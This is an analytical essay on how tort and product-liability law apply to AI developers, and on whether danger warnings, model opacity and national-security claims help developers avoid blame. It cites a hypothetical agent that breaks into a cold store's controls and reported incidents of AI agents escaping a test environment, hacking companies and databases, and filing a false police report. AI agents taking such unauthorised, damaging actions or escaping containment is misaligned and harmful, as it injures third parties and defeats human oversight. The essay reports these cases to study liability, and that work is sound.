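# How warnings, opacity and national security can shift blame away from AI developers

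## Who can be made to pay when an AI system causes harm

AI liability law determines who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system, and under what conditions. In the United States and other common-law countries, most of the rules come from tort law, which judges have developed case by case and which lets injured people sue for money. Legislatures can override those rules, and some have started to write their own for AI. Courts have ruled on few cases about the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, announced a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which should eventually give courts some common principles. Mark Geistfeld, one of the project's two leaders, said at the time that there was not yet enough case law to summarise.

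Suppose a property company sets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to cut an office block's electricity bill. The agent gets into the control system of a cold store on the same power supply and turns off the refrigeration, spoiling the stock. The cold store's owner has never used the model behind the agent, has no contract with anybody who built it and has read nothing about it. She sues the model's developer, the company that trained it. The developer makes three arguments in its defence. First, it published a report before release warning that the model sometimes takes drastic steps nobody asked for. Second, nobody, including its own engineers, can explain why the model did this, so nobody could have foreseen it. Third, the armed forces rely on the model, so a large award against the developer would hurt the country.

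She could also sue the deployer, which here is the property company that built the model into its work. That is often the easier claim. Air Canada, for example, argued that it was not responsible for a discount its website chatbot had promised a passenger because the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) treats the ruling as a possible precedent for a duty of care on every company that uses a chatbot. But a deployer may have little money, and it usually cannot repair the model. The developer can, so it matters a great deal whether the developer's defences succeed.

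### What the claimant has to prove

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win, a claimant must prove all four of its elements: duty, breach, causation and damages (LibreTexts, *Negligence*).

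Duty means that the law required the developer to take care towards her. In the nineteenth century her claim would have failed here, because only people who had a contract with the seller of a product could sue in tort over it. Lawfare, a site on law and security, credits *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case, with ending that rule. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company today owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.

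As part of the security argument, a developer could claim that it owes no duty of care because the country needs its models. Judges sometimes rule that no duty exists in a whole category of cases because liability would do too much harm to the community, and they can do this before a jury hears the case. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

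The type of loss also matters. Spoiled stock is property damage, which the general duty covers. Ramakrishnan thinks an owner defrauded by the agent might have no negligence claim under current doctrine, even against a careless developer, because negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

Breach means that the developer did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done. The developer relies on the published warning mainly at this stage, arguing that disclosure was the reasonable precaution and that whoever used the model afterwards accepted the risk. The developer can also raise the security argument again, because courts weigh the social value of an activity against its dangers. It can again claim that the behaviour was unexplainable, this time arguing that nobody can take precautions against what nobody can predict.

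To prove causation, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the developer's place would have expected it. An unexplainable model causes her the most trouble with the first requirement. Suppose she proves that the developer skipped a safety test. She must still show that the test would have caught the fault or stopped the release, and she cannot trace that link through the model's inner workings.

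The second part depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent would switch off a neighbour's refrigerators, but many people predicted that agents would sometimes break into systems without authorisation. *Acting with AI* (2026) takes seriously the argument that courts should ask about the broad class of failure. It concludes that this helps to establish a duty of care but does not settle how to divide fault among the several people and companies involved. Courts also use the term "foreseeability" loosely. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. A developer can also argue that somebody else's act was the true cause. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into dropping its safeguards).

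"Nobody can explain it" combines two problems that the owner of the cold store will face separately. Technical opacity is the difficulty, even for the developer, of explaining why a model produced an output. Organisational opacity is outsiders' lack of access to the developer's records, tests and decisions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) addresses organisational opacity, arguing that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability. Fixing this requires no advance in the science of neural networks, and a court order to hand over the test results would help a great deal.

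The developer does not dispute the fourth element, damage. The stock is ruined, and someone can calculate the loss. Claims over some other AI harms fail on this element. Election interference, for example, may be serious, but it is hard to treat as an injury to a particular person or her property.

### When the model counts as a product

Product liability is a separate set of rules for people who sell or distribute defective products. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an American Law Institute summary reproduced in NYU Law course notes, recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings, and a claim based on it is called failure to warn.

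Lawyers often call product liability strict, meaning that the defendant pays however careful it was. That is accurate for manufacturing defects, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that claimants who complain about a design or a warning now have to show something close to negligence. A bad tendency in an AI model is normally present in every copy, and Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would treat such a flaw as a manufacturing defect. The cold-store owner would therefore have to argue about design or warnings, and the developer could again raise its defences.

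The two tests for a design defect would affect her claim differently. CALI's casebook chapter *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* describes the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. That standard is a problem for someone who was never a user. After a criminal turned fertiliser into a weapon, a federal appeals court dismissed a victim's claim against the manufacturer partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The risk-utility test turns on whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. California's version is more favourable to claimants. Once she proves that the design was a substantial factor in her loss, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A 1985 European directive used a still broader test, based on whether the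 product provided the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

The rules on warnings are vaguer. A warning is inadequate if a reasonable one would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, says this standard has troubled courts and commentators.

Courts have not settled whether product liability applies to AI models. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot built on a language model was a product, but the parties later settled. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Product liability, unlike negligence, also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. It would therefore not cover harm from a model that the developer was only testing or using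 in-house, as when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company.

Under a truly strict rule, the owner would not have to prove breach. She would have to prove only that the model caused her loss and how large the loss was, and the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. American courts already apply such a rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. A published warning would lose most of its value as proof of care. Technical opacity would matter less, because the owner would have to trace her loss to the model but not to a particular skipped test. The security argument would still be relevant, mainly as a reason for judges or legislators not to adopt the rule.

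### How much care is reasonable

California juries in negligence cases are told little more than to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Judge Learned Hand (1947) made the best-known attempt to be more exact in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the barge's mooring lines, the lines gave way, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner, who was claiming compensation, had also been careless.

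Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability follows if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm:

B < P × L

The owner had to bear part of its own loss because keeping an attendant aboard during working hours would have cost little compared with the risk in a crowded harbour. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the version economists later derived from it. The example below follows the economists' version, which is the one in general use.

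Each of the developer's arguments can be stated as a claim about P or B. A warning may lower P, if users who read it take more care. Opacity makes P hard to estimate, and a developer would like the court to accept that there was no duty to act on a probability nobody could estimate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* objects that developers should not be able to forecast their systems' benefits with confidence and then plead that the harms were unpredictable. National security can raise B, because if the only fix would remove a capability that the armed forces use, the burden includes that loss as well as the engineers' time.

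### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer knows of a fault that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss to outsiders. The expected loss is therefore $500,000 a year. A fix that costs $300,000 a year would remove the risk. Under Hand's formula, the developer should make the fix because it costs less than the expected loss.

The developer expects to pay a different sum, because victims do not always win. If they win 80% of the time, leaving the fault alone costs the developer $400,000 a year in expected damages. That is still more than the fix costs, so a developer that cares only about money would make the fix. Now suppose the developer can publish a warning at no cost. Courts might decide that the warning means users accepted the risk, which would cut the victims' chance of winning to 20%. Or they might treat it as proof that the developer knew of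 the danger and did nothing. Victims would then still win 80% of the time, and juries would triple the awards by adding punitive damages, which is money beyond compensation meant to punish knowing or reckless conduct.

| If the developer leaves the fault | Victims win | Award if they win | Developer expects to pay per year | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | $500 million | $400,000 | Fix it |
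| Warning protects the developer | 20% | $500 million | $100,000 | Leave it |
| Warning proves knowledge | 80% | $1.5 billion | $1.2 million | Fix it |

Hand's formula gives the same result in every row, because the fault is equally dangerous and costs the same to fix. Only the damages the developer expects to pay differ. If *w* is the chance that victims win and *m* is the multiple of their loss that a court awards, the developer expects to pay P × L × *w* × *m*. It has a financial reason to make the fix only if that amount exceeds B, which with these numbers means *w* × *m* must exceed 0.6. In the middle row *w* × *m* is 0.2, so the developer saves $300,000 by not making the fix, and outsiders still face an expected loss of $500,000 a year, of which they recover a fifth.

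The bottom row is less reassuring if the fix costs $450,000, which Hand's formula would still require the developer to spend. A developer that says nothing expects to pay $400,000, so it leaves the fault in place. If it published the warning, it would face $1.2 million and would have to spend the $450,000 on the fix. Silence therefore saves it $50,000 a year. A rule that increases liability for known risks can make developers wary of documenting those risks, or even of looking for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits could have this effect.

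The same calculation applies when the government protects developers from claims. A liability shield is a law that bars or limits claims against developers who meet stated conditions. If the only condition is to publish the warning, *w* drops to zero and the developer has no financial reason to make even a very cheap fix. If the condition is to make the $300,000 fix, the developer makes it, because skipping it would leave an expected bill of $400,000. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could also reduce *w* to zero if Congress removed state injury claims and put nothing in their place.

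The example ignores the fact that warnings can frighten customers. It also assumes a known value of P, which nobody knows for a new model even to within a factor of ten. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so losses beyond the point of bankruptcy do not add to what it expects to pay. Companies also care about their reputations, and Ramakrishnan cites research in which the bad publicity from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the damages did. The tripled award is also far from automatic, because punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct rather than ordinary carelessness, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

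### Motive, effect and the four views

The arithmetic shows what a developer would gain from a warning, but not why any developer has published one. A company may warn the public out of real alarm and find that the warning helps it in court, or warn for cynical reasons and give its opponents their best evidence against it.

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its reply that November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, and it pointed to its published safety scorecard. A public safety document thus became part of a legal defence, but this does not show that OpenAI published it for that purpose. Showing that would require other evidence, such as internal messages or testimony from the people who decided to publish it. Similarly, if a judge one day treats a developer's warning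 as proof of recklessness, that will not show that the warning was sincere.

The debate includes four views of the developer's answers. They differ on which row of the table describes the real world and on what to do if that row is the wrong one.

The blame-avoidance view (the middle row) is that opacity, talk of danger and appeals to security help developers escape responsibility. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts tobacco companies, which cast doubt on the evidence of harm, with AI companies, which in his account flood the public with warnings of possible future harms. Calling this a "strategy" is a claim about motive as well as effect, and each needs its own evidence.

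The exposure view is that public warnings make developers easier to sue, as in the bottom row. It starts from the ordinary rule of evidence that claimants in product cases can use a company's own safety reports to prove what it knew or should have foreseen. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes this principle as well established.

According to the exchange view, developers who disclose risks should receive legal protection in return. Its supporters tend to accept the bottom row and worry that it encourages developers to stay silent about risks. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this approach the "carrot", which gives companies immunity from liability if they submit to measures such as outside audits and transparency disclosures.

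Supporters of strict liability think developers should pay for certain harms whether or not they were careless. They would prefer that the amount owed not depend on how a court reads a warning. If victims could always prove that the model caused their loss, the developer in the example would expect to pay the full $500,000 with or without a warning, so it would make the fix whether it cost $300,000 or $450,000.

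## The view that danger talk helps developers avoid blame

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined many leading AI scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the statement as a prominent expression of the fear that AI could escape human control. Companies seldom warn the public that their own products might kill everyone, and critics soon asked what these companies stood to gain.

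On the blame-avoidance view, danger talk benefits developers by changing whom people hold responsible, and for what. If the public debate is about extinction, the cold-store owner's spoiled stock looks trivial. If the story is that AI escapes human control, people blame the agent instead of the company that trained it. If only developers understand the danger, legislators and judges will rely on them to define what counts as safe. And if a rival country might build the same thing first, strict safety standards start to look too risky. A developer could benefit from any of these shifts without raising it as a defence in court, because the shift may keep legislators from writing the rules a claimant would need.

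### From present harm to future harm

Kayser-Bril, who runs the journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, describes the history of the first shift. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the science on smoking by calling for more research. Nuclear companies also played down their risks. AI executives instead emphasized the risks of their technology. In March 2023, some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it.

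European politicians were negotiating the EU's AI Act at the time and were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech. Seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

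The statements and their dates are on record, but the claim that the warnings caused the retreat is an inference. Kayser-Bril is also openly guessing about motive. He can name the hotel and month in which the tobacco companies met, but for the AI companies he thinks it "more likely" that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept using it.

The journalist Lovely, who is sceptical of the blame-avoidance view, provides firmer evidence for it in a collection of executives' statements. In May 2023 the software company Humanloop published a summary of a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the summary, Altman favoured rules for future models but saw no danger in the current ones and opposed any restrictions on them. Humanloop took the post down at OpenAI's request. That November Altman told an audience in San Francisco that "current models are fine" and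 that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary for the next couple of generations. This is the division between present and future that the critics describe, though it may also have been his honest estimate of where the danger lay.

### From the company to the machine

In June 2026 the computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, criticized an Anthropic report called "When AI builds itself", about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Newport compared it to an imaginary white paper in which Ford worries that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and regrets that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. People would not accept Ford treating the danger as outside its control, because Ford designed the trucks and could stop selling them.

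In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan similarly objects to the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. He thinks it makes a series of investments and decisions look like a natural force. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, warns that organisations may overstate how independent their systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them. Critics of the phrase "rogue agent" share this concern.

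Danger talk could plausibly lead people to blame a model instead of its developer, but blaming the model is a weak legal defence. A model has no money and cannot be a defendant, so blaming it helps a developer only if a court also decides that the developer could not have foreseen what the model did. Air Canada lost a case in which it tried to blame its chatbot.

### Who gets to judge the danger

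O'Sullivan calls AI executives "reluctant guardians" who claim to carry a terrible responsibility that conveniently requires large investments and little regulation. He is sure this sleight of hand is deliberate, calling it "neither accidental nor benign". His evidence is what executives have said and how their companies have behaved, above all that they race to build what they warn against. This is good evidence of inconsistency, but it does not establish intent.

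Tobias Osborne, a theoretical physicist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued in an essay that fear of a future apocalypse lets companies escape responsibility for harm they are doing now. His examples were badly paid data labelling, the copying of artists' work without consent and the environmental damage done by data centres. He told Business Insider, which reported on the essay in January 2026, that AI firms which pose as guardians against catastrophe are treated as "national-security actors rather than product vendors", and that this weakens their liability.

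The harms Osborne lists are real enough to debate individually. He infers that the warnings dilute liability, but he pointed to no claim that failed because a judge saw the defendant as a guardian of civilisation. His remedy is also in tension with that inference, because he wants policymakers to apply existing product liability and duty-of-care law to AI, which assumes that this law is still available. If it is, the warnings have made officials reluctant to use the law but have not removed it.

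Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows how hard it is to interpret a single decision. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in April 2026 the company was so worried about the model's hacking abilities that it delayed general release and gave access only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare defences. A private company decided who could be trusted with a dangerous tool, which is what critics mean by a shift of authority. But a developer taking the care that negligence law requires would also hold back a dangerous product.

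### The arms race and weaker safety standards

Engineers have long had a method for judging whether a machine is safe enough, which Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped pioneer. Specialists estimate the risk, society decides through its representatives and regulators how much risk it will tolerate, and the machine's risk has to stay under that limit. For nuclear power, Starr suggested a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ended with estimating the risk.

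Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which amounts to using safety engineers' terms without the limits that came with them. Their best example is the safety case, which used to mean a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term for something that helps to set a safety target, when the target should already exist. Other frameworks contain claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining catastrophe. By comparison, the strictest standard grade for safety equipment allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed.

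Khlaaf and West present the arms race as an excuse for weaker safety checks, because careful assurance looks like delay if America must adopt AI faster than China. They quote Vice President Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety". They also describe a US defence task force that was supposed to work out how to evaluate large models for military use. It relied on general tests of capability and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations.

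Anyone can check the changed definitions and the missing numbers, but the reasons for them are less clear. Khlaaf and West write that the weakening may be purposeful or inadvertent, yet elsewhere they call the arms race a "pretense", which is a claim about motive. A more innocent explanation for at least part of the weakening is that a method designed for one reactor on one site does not transfer easily to a model with thousands of uses, most of which other companies will choose.

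The effect on blame could still be large. Courts consider normal industry practice when deciding what reasonable care required, though they are not bound by it. Khlaaf and West also note that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones. A developer that met a loose standard could cite it against the cold-store owner, even if nobody had loosened the standard for that purpose.

### Does attention really move?

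The first mechanism is the easiest to test, and Hoes and Gilardi tested part of it. In three experiments in 2024, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Throughout, people thought these harms much more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave weak evidence of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

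This is decent evidence that people can worry about more than one thing at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the evidence doesn't show what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention, where Kayser-Bril thinks the damage occurs.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) went through the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. They argue that ChatGPT explains the rush of investment better than extinction talk does. They also argue that executives can be prominent without issuing warnings, since those in tobacco and energy dominated policy debates while minimising their industries' risks. In California, they note, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present harms but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Uuk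 works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause, so the researchers are not neutral, but the California example is easy to check.

O'Sullivan's own examples somewhat weaken his argument. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, reserved its strongest obligations for the largest models, and that the EU's AI Act devotes a section to risks that may never arrive. Warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance may have lost out, but the order required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government and show that they stayed within safety limits. If the warnings helped bring about those requirements, they gave developers more duties.

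### What executives have said, and when

In December 2024, Lovely found in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that the biggest technology companies were mostly not the keenest promoters of extinction talk, as they should be if such talk is good for technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea overhyped, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company to say outright that AI threatened human existence. But the leaders of the specialised labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had all said that AI could lead to extinction.

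The split has since become a quarrel. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and accused AI leaders of having "ulterior reasons" for their warnings, as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also urged governments to rely on existing laws rather than write new ones for AI. His position shows that people can also argue against regulation by denying the danger.

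Lovely's survey refutes the theory that Big Tech as a whole invented the extinction story. It is much weaker evidence against a narrower claim about the specialised labs, because their leaders are the ones who give the warnings, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in one of them.

The timing of the warnings is harder for critics to explain. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not formally exist for most of another year, so he had no product that anyone could sue over. He became more optimistic as the company grew. In January 2023 his worst case was still "lights out for all of us", but when senators asked him a similar question under oath that May, he did not mention extinction, and a long post in September 2024 named only disruption to jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put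 the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% in October 2023 and was avoiding such numbers a year later. If developers used warnings to avoid liability, they should have issued more of them as their companies gained customers and money. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and above all the fear of regulation discouraged them from doing so.

That trend did not last. Anthropic published the report that annoyed Newport, and in September 2026 several of its employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* discusses these posts. The employees were posting on their own account, and nobody has shown that the posts were part of a corporate strategy.

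### Sincere warnings with convenient effects

There is good reason to think many of the warnings are sincere. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) is about a warning from a researcher who had already left Anthropic. An employee at one of the leading labs told Lovely that the founders' concern was "usually" genuine.

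Newport argues that it doesn't matter whether AI companies' warnings are sincere. If companies believe what they say, they should stop building, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. He leaves out the possibility that a company believes the danger is real but thinks the world is safer with a cautious developer in the lead. A person can hold that belief honestly, even though it may be mistaken and is certainly profitable.

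A better reply does not depend on developers' motives. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, observe that extinction is a comfortable risk for a business to worry about, because either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it does not and profits no longer matter. Neither outcome costs the company anything next year, whereas a duty to compensate people its chatbot has manipulated would. A company can therefore fund real safety research by sincere researchers and still look more responsible than its treatment of present harms deserves.

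The reply also addresses a difficulty that Swoboda and colleagues raise. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this to show that the company preferred silence to danger talk. But a company can talk about danger in general while keeping its employees quiet about specific failures. An employee's account of a particular skipped test might win a claimant's case, whereas a general warning about superintelligence gives the claimant almost nothing to use.

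### What would count as evidence

Whatever developers' motives, the view makes a claim about results that can be checked. The clearest evidence would be a court ruling in a developer's favour because of its warnings, the opacity of its model or its importance to national security, in a case it would otherwise have lost. Kayser-Bril, Osborne, and Khlaaf and West cite no such ruling. Kayser-Bril's one recent courtroom example recalls the tobacco industry's defence. When Meta and YouTube were accused in 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence of harm was too weak.

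A law would also support this view if it protected developers and legislators gave the danger, or the race, as their reason. Illinois's SB 3444, a proposed liability shield, is one candidate. Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 partly supports the view. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, although it addressed the catastrophes that OpenAI's leader had warned about. Newsom's stated reasons included the burden on the state's AI companies in a competitive global market, which is close to the arms-race argument but doesn't depend on anyone being distracted by talk of catastrophe.

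The last kind of evidence would be a measured change in blame. Researchers could show the developer's warnings to one of two groups, then describe the cold-store accident to both and ask how much the developer should pay. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how worried they were, not whom they would blame, and a worried juror might well make the developer pay more.

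## The view that public warnings make developers easier to sue

Worried jurors would help the cold-store owner's lawyer, and AI executives have said plenty that could worry them. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) imagine a claimant's lawyer reading out the public warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, then telling the jury that their companies released the product anyway. The exposure view is about how such warnings work as evidence, while the blame-avoidance view is mostly about politics and public opinion.

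### From a warning to punitive damages

The owner has to show that a reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm. Normally she would pay an expert to testify about what the field knew. If the developer reported before release that its model sometimes takes drastic steps nobody asked for, she can show the jury that report instead. The hearsay rule excludes many out-of-court statements, but it does not stop a claimant from using a defendant's own statements against it. The report also makes it hard for the developer to argue both that it warned everyone and that nobody could have known.

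Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot prove negligence by pointing to precautions the defendant took after the accident, including a new warning. The rule exists partly so that companies won't delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. It does not protect a developer that published its warning before the accident.

To prove knowledge, the owner has to show what this particular developer knew. The best evidence is usually internal, such as test results, incident reports and messages between engineers. Claimants get these records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant documents. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to have left an unusually large number of such records, and expect lawyers to search them with AI.

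A developer that knew of a danger and released its system anyway can face punitive damages. In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have shared in that disregard or approved the conduct. This requirement often protects large companies, because the people who knew about a fault may have ranked well below those who made the decisions, but it protects a developer less if its chief executive has publicly described the danger.

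The Ford Pinto litigation is the classic American example. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and the company could have improved it for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

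Ford had not warned the public, but its test results and its decision not to spend the money were enough for it to lose. VandeHei and Allen oversimplify when they write that punitive damages depend on whether a company "knew the danger and shipped anyway". Every carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, but courts do not treat it as reckless for selling them. The claimant also needs evidence that the company consciously ignored a danger it should have done something about, and a cheap precaution that the company rejected is about the best evidence there is.

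### Can a warning prove care instead?

VandeHei and Allen also say that developers would probably answer that they spoke about the dangers often and took pains to protect users. Most of the strength of this answer comes from the claim about protecting users.

Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry potential legal weight. They also want courts to judge reasonableness by what specialists know about the potential risks.

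On this view, a developer's warning helps to establish what precautions it should have taken. If it has reported that its agents sometimes access systems without permission, a reasonable developer in its position would guard against that. If it has also adopted a safety framework and then skips a step, the claimant can judge its conduct against the framework. Courts generally treat a breach of a company's own rules as some evidence of carelessness but not as proof, since a company may promise more than the law requires.

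Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. Their best evidence comes from nuclear power. Decker and Rauhut, who studied security at nuclear operators, consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its exposure and make insurance easier to get. The cautionary case is Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where Juraku and Sugawara found that the system of nuclear governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formal procedures continued as usual.

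The finding may not fully apply to AI developers, because they mostly do not face the licences and inspections that nuclear operators work under. But it is compatible with the Pinto case. Whether a record of a known risk helps or hurts a company depends on whether the company dealt with the risk. A developer that publishes a warning and also makes the $300,000 fix from the earlier example has little to fear from the warning. If it publishes the warning instead of making the fix, it has created evidence against itself, unless it can persuade the court that warning people was a sufficient precaution.

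### A lawsuit built on executives' warnings

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits tried to use the industry's warnings against it on a much larger scale. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two from SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The nonprofits accuse the companies of "knowingly" building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

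The advocacy groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over business practices that break another law. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Those phrases resemble California's definition of a public nuisance.

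The evidence includes both warnings and incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the events of July 2026. The nonprofits allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. They also describe agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

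The nonprofits also cite the companies' own acknowledgements that AI might one day destroy humanity. As examples of such statements, the Associated Press cited Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". The nonprofits object that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable, which is close to Newport's complaint about the imaginary Ford white paper.

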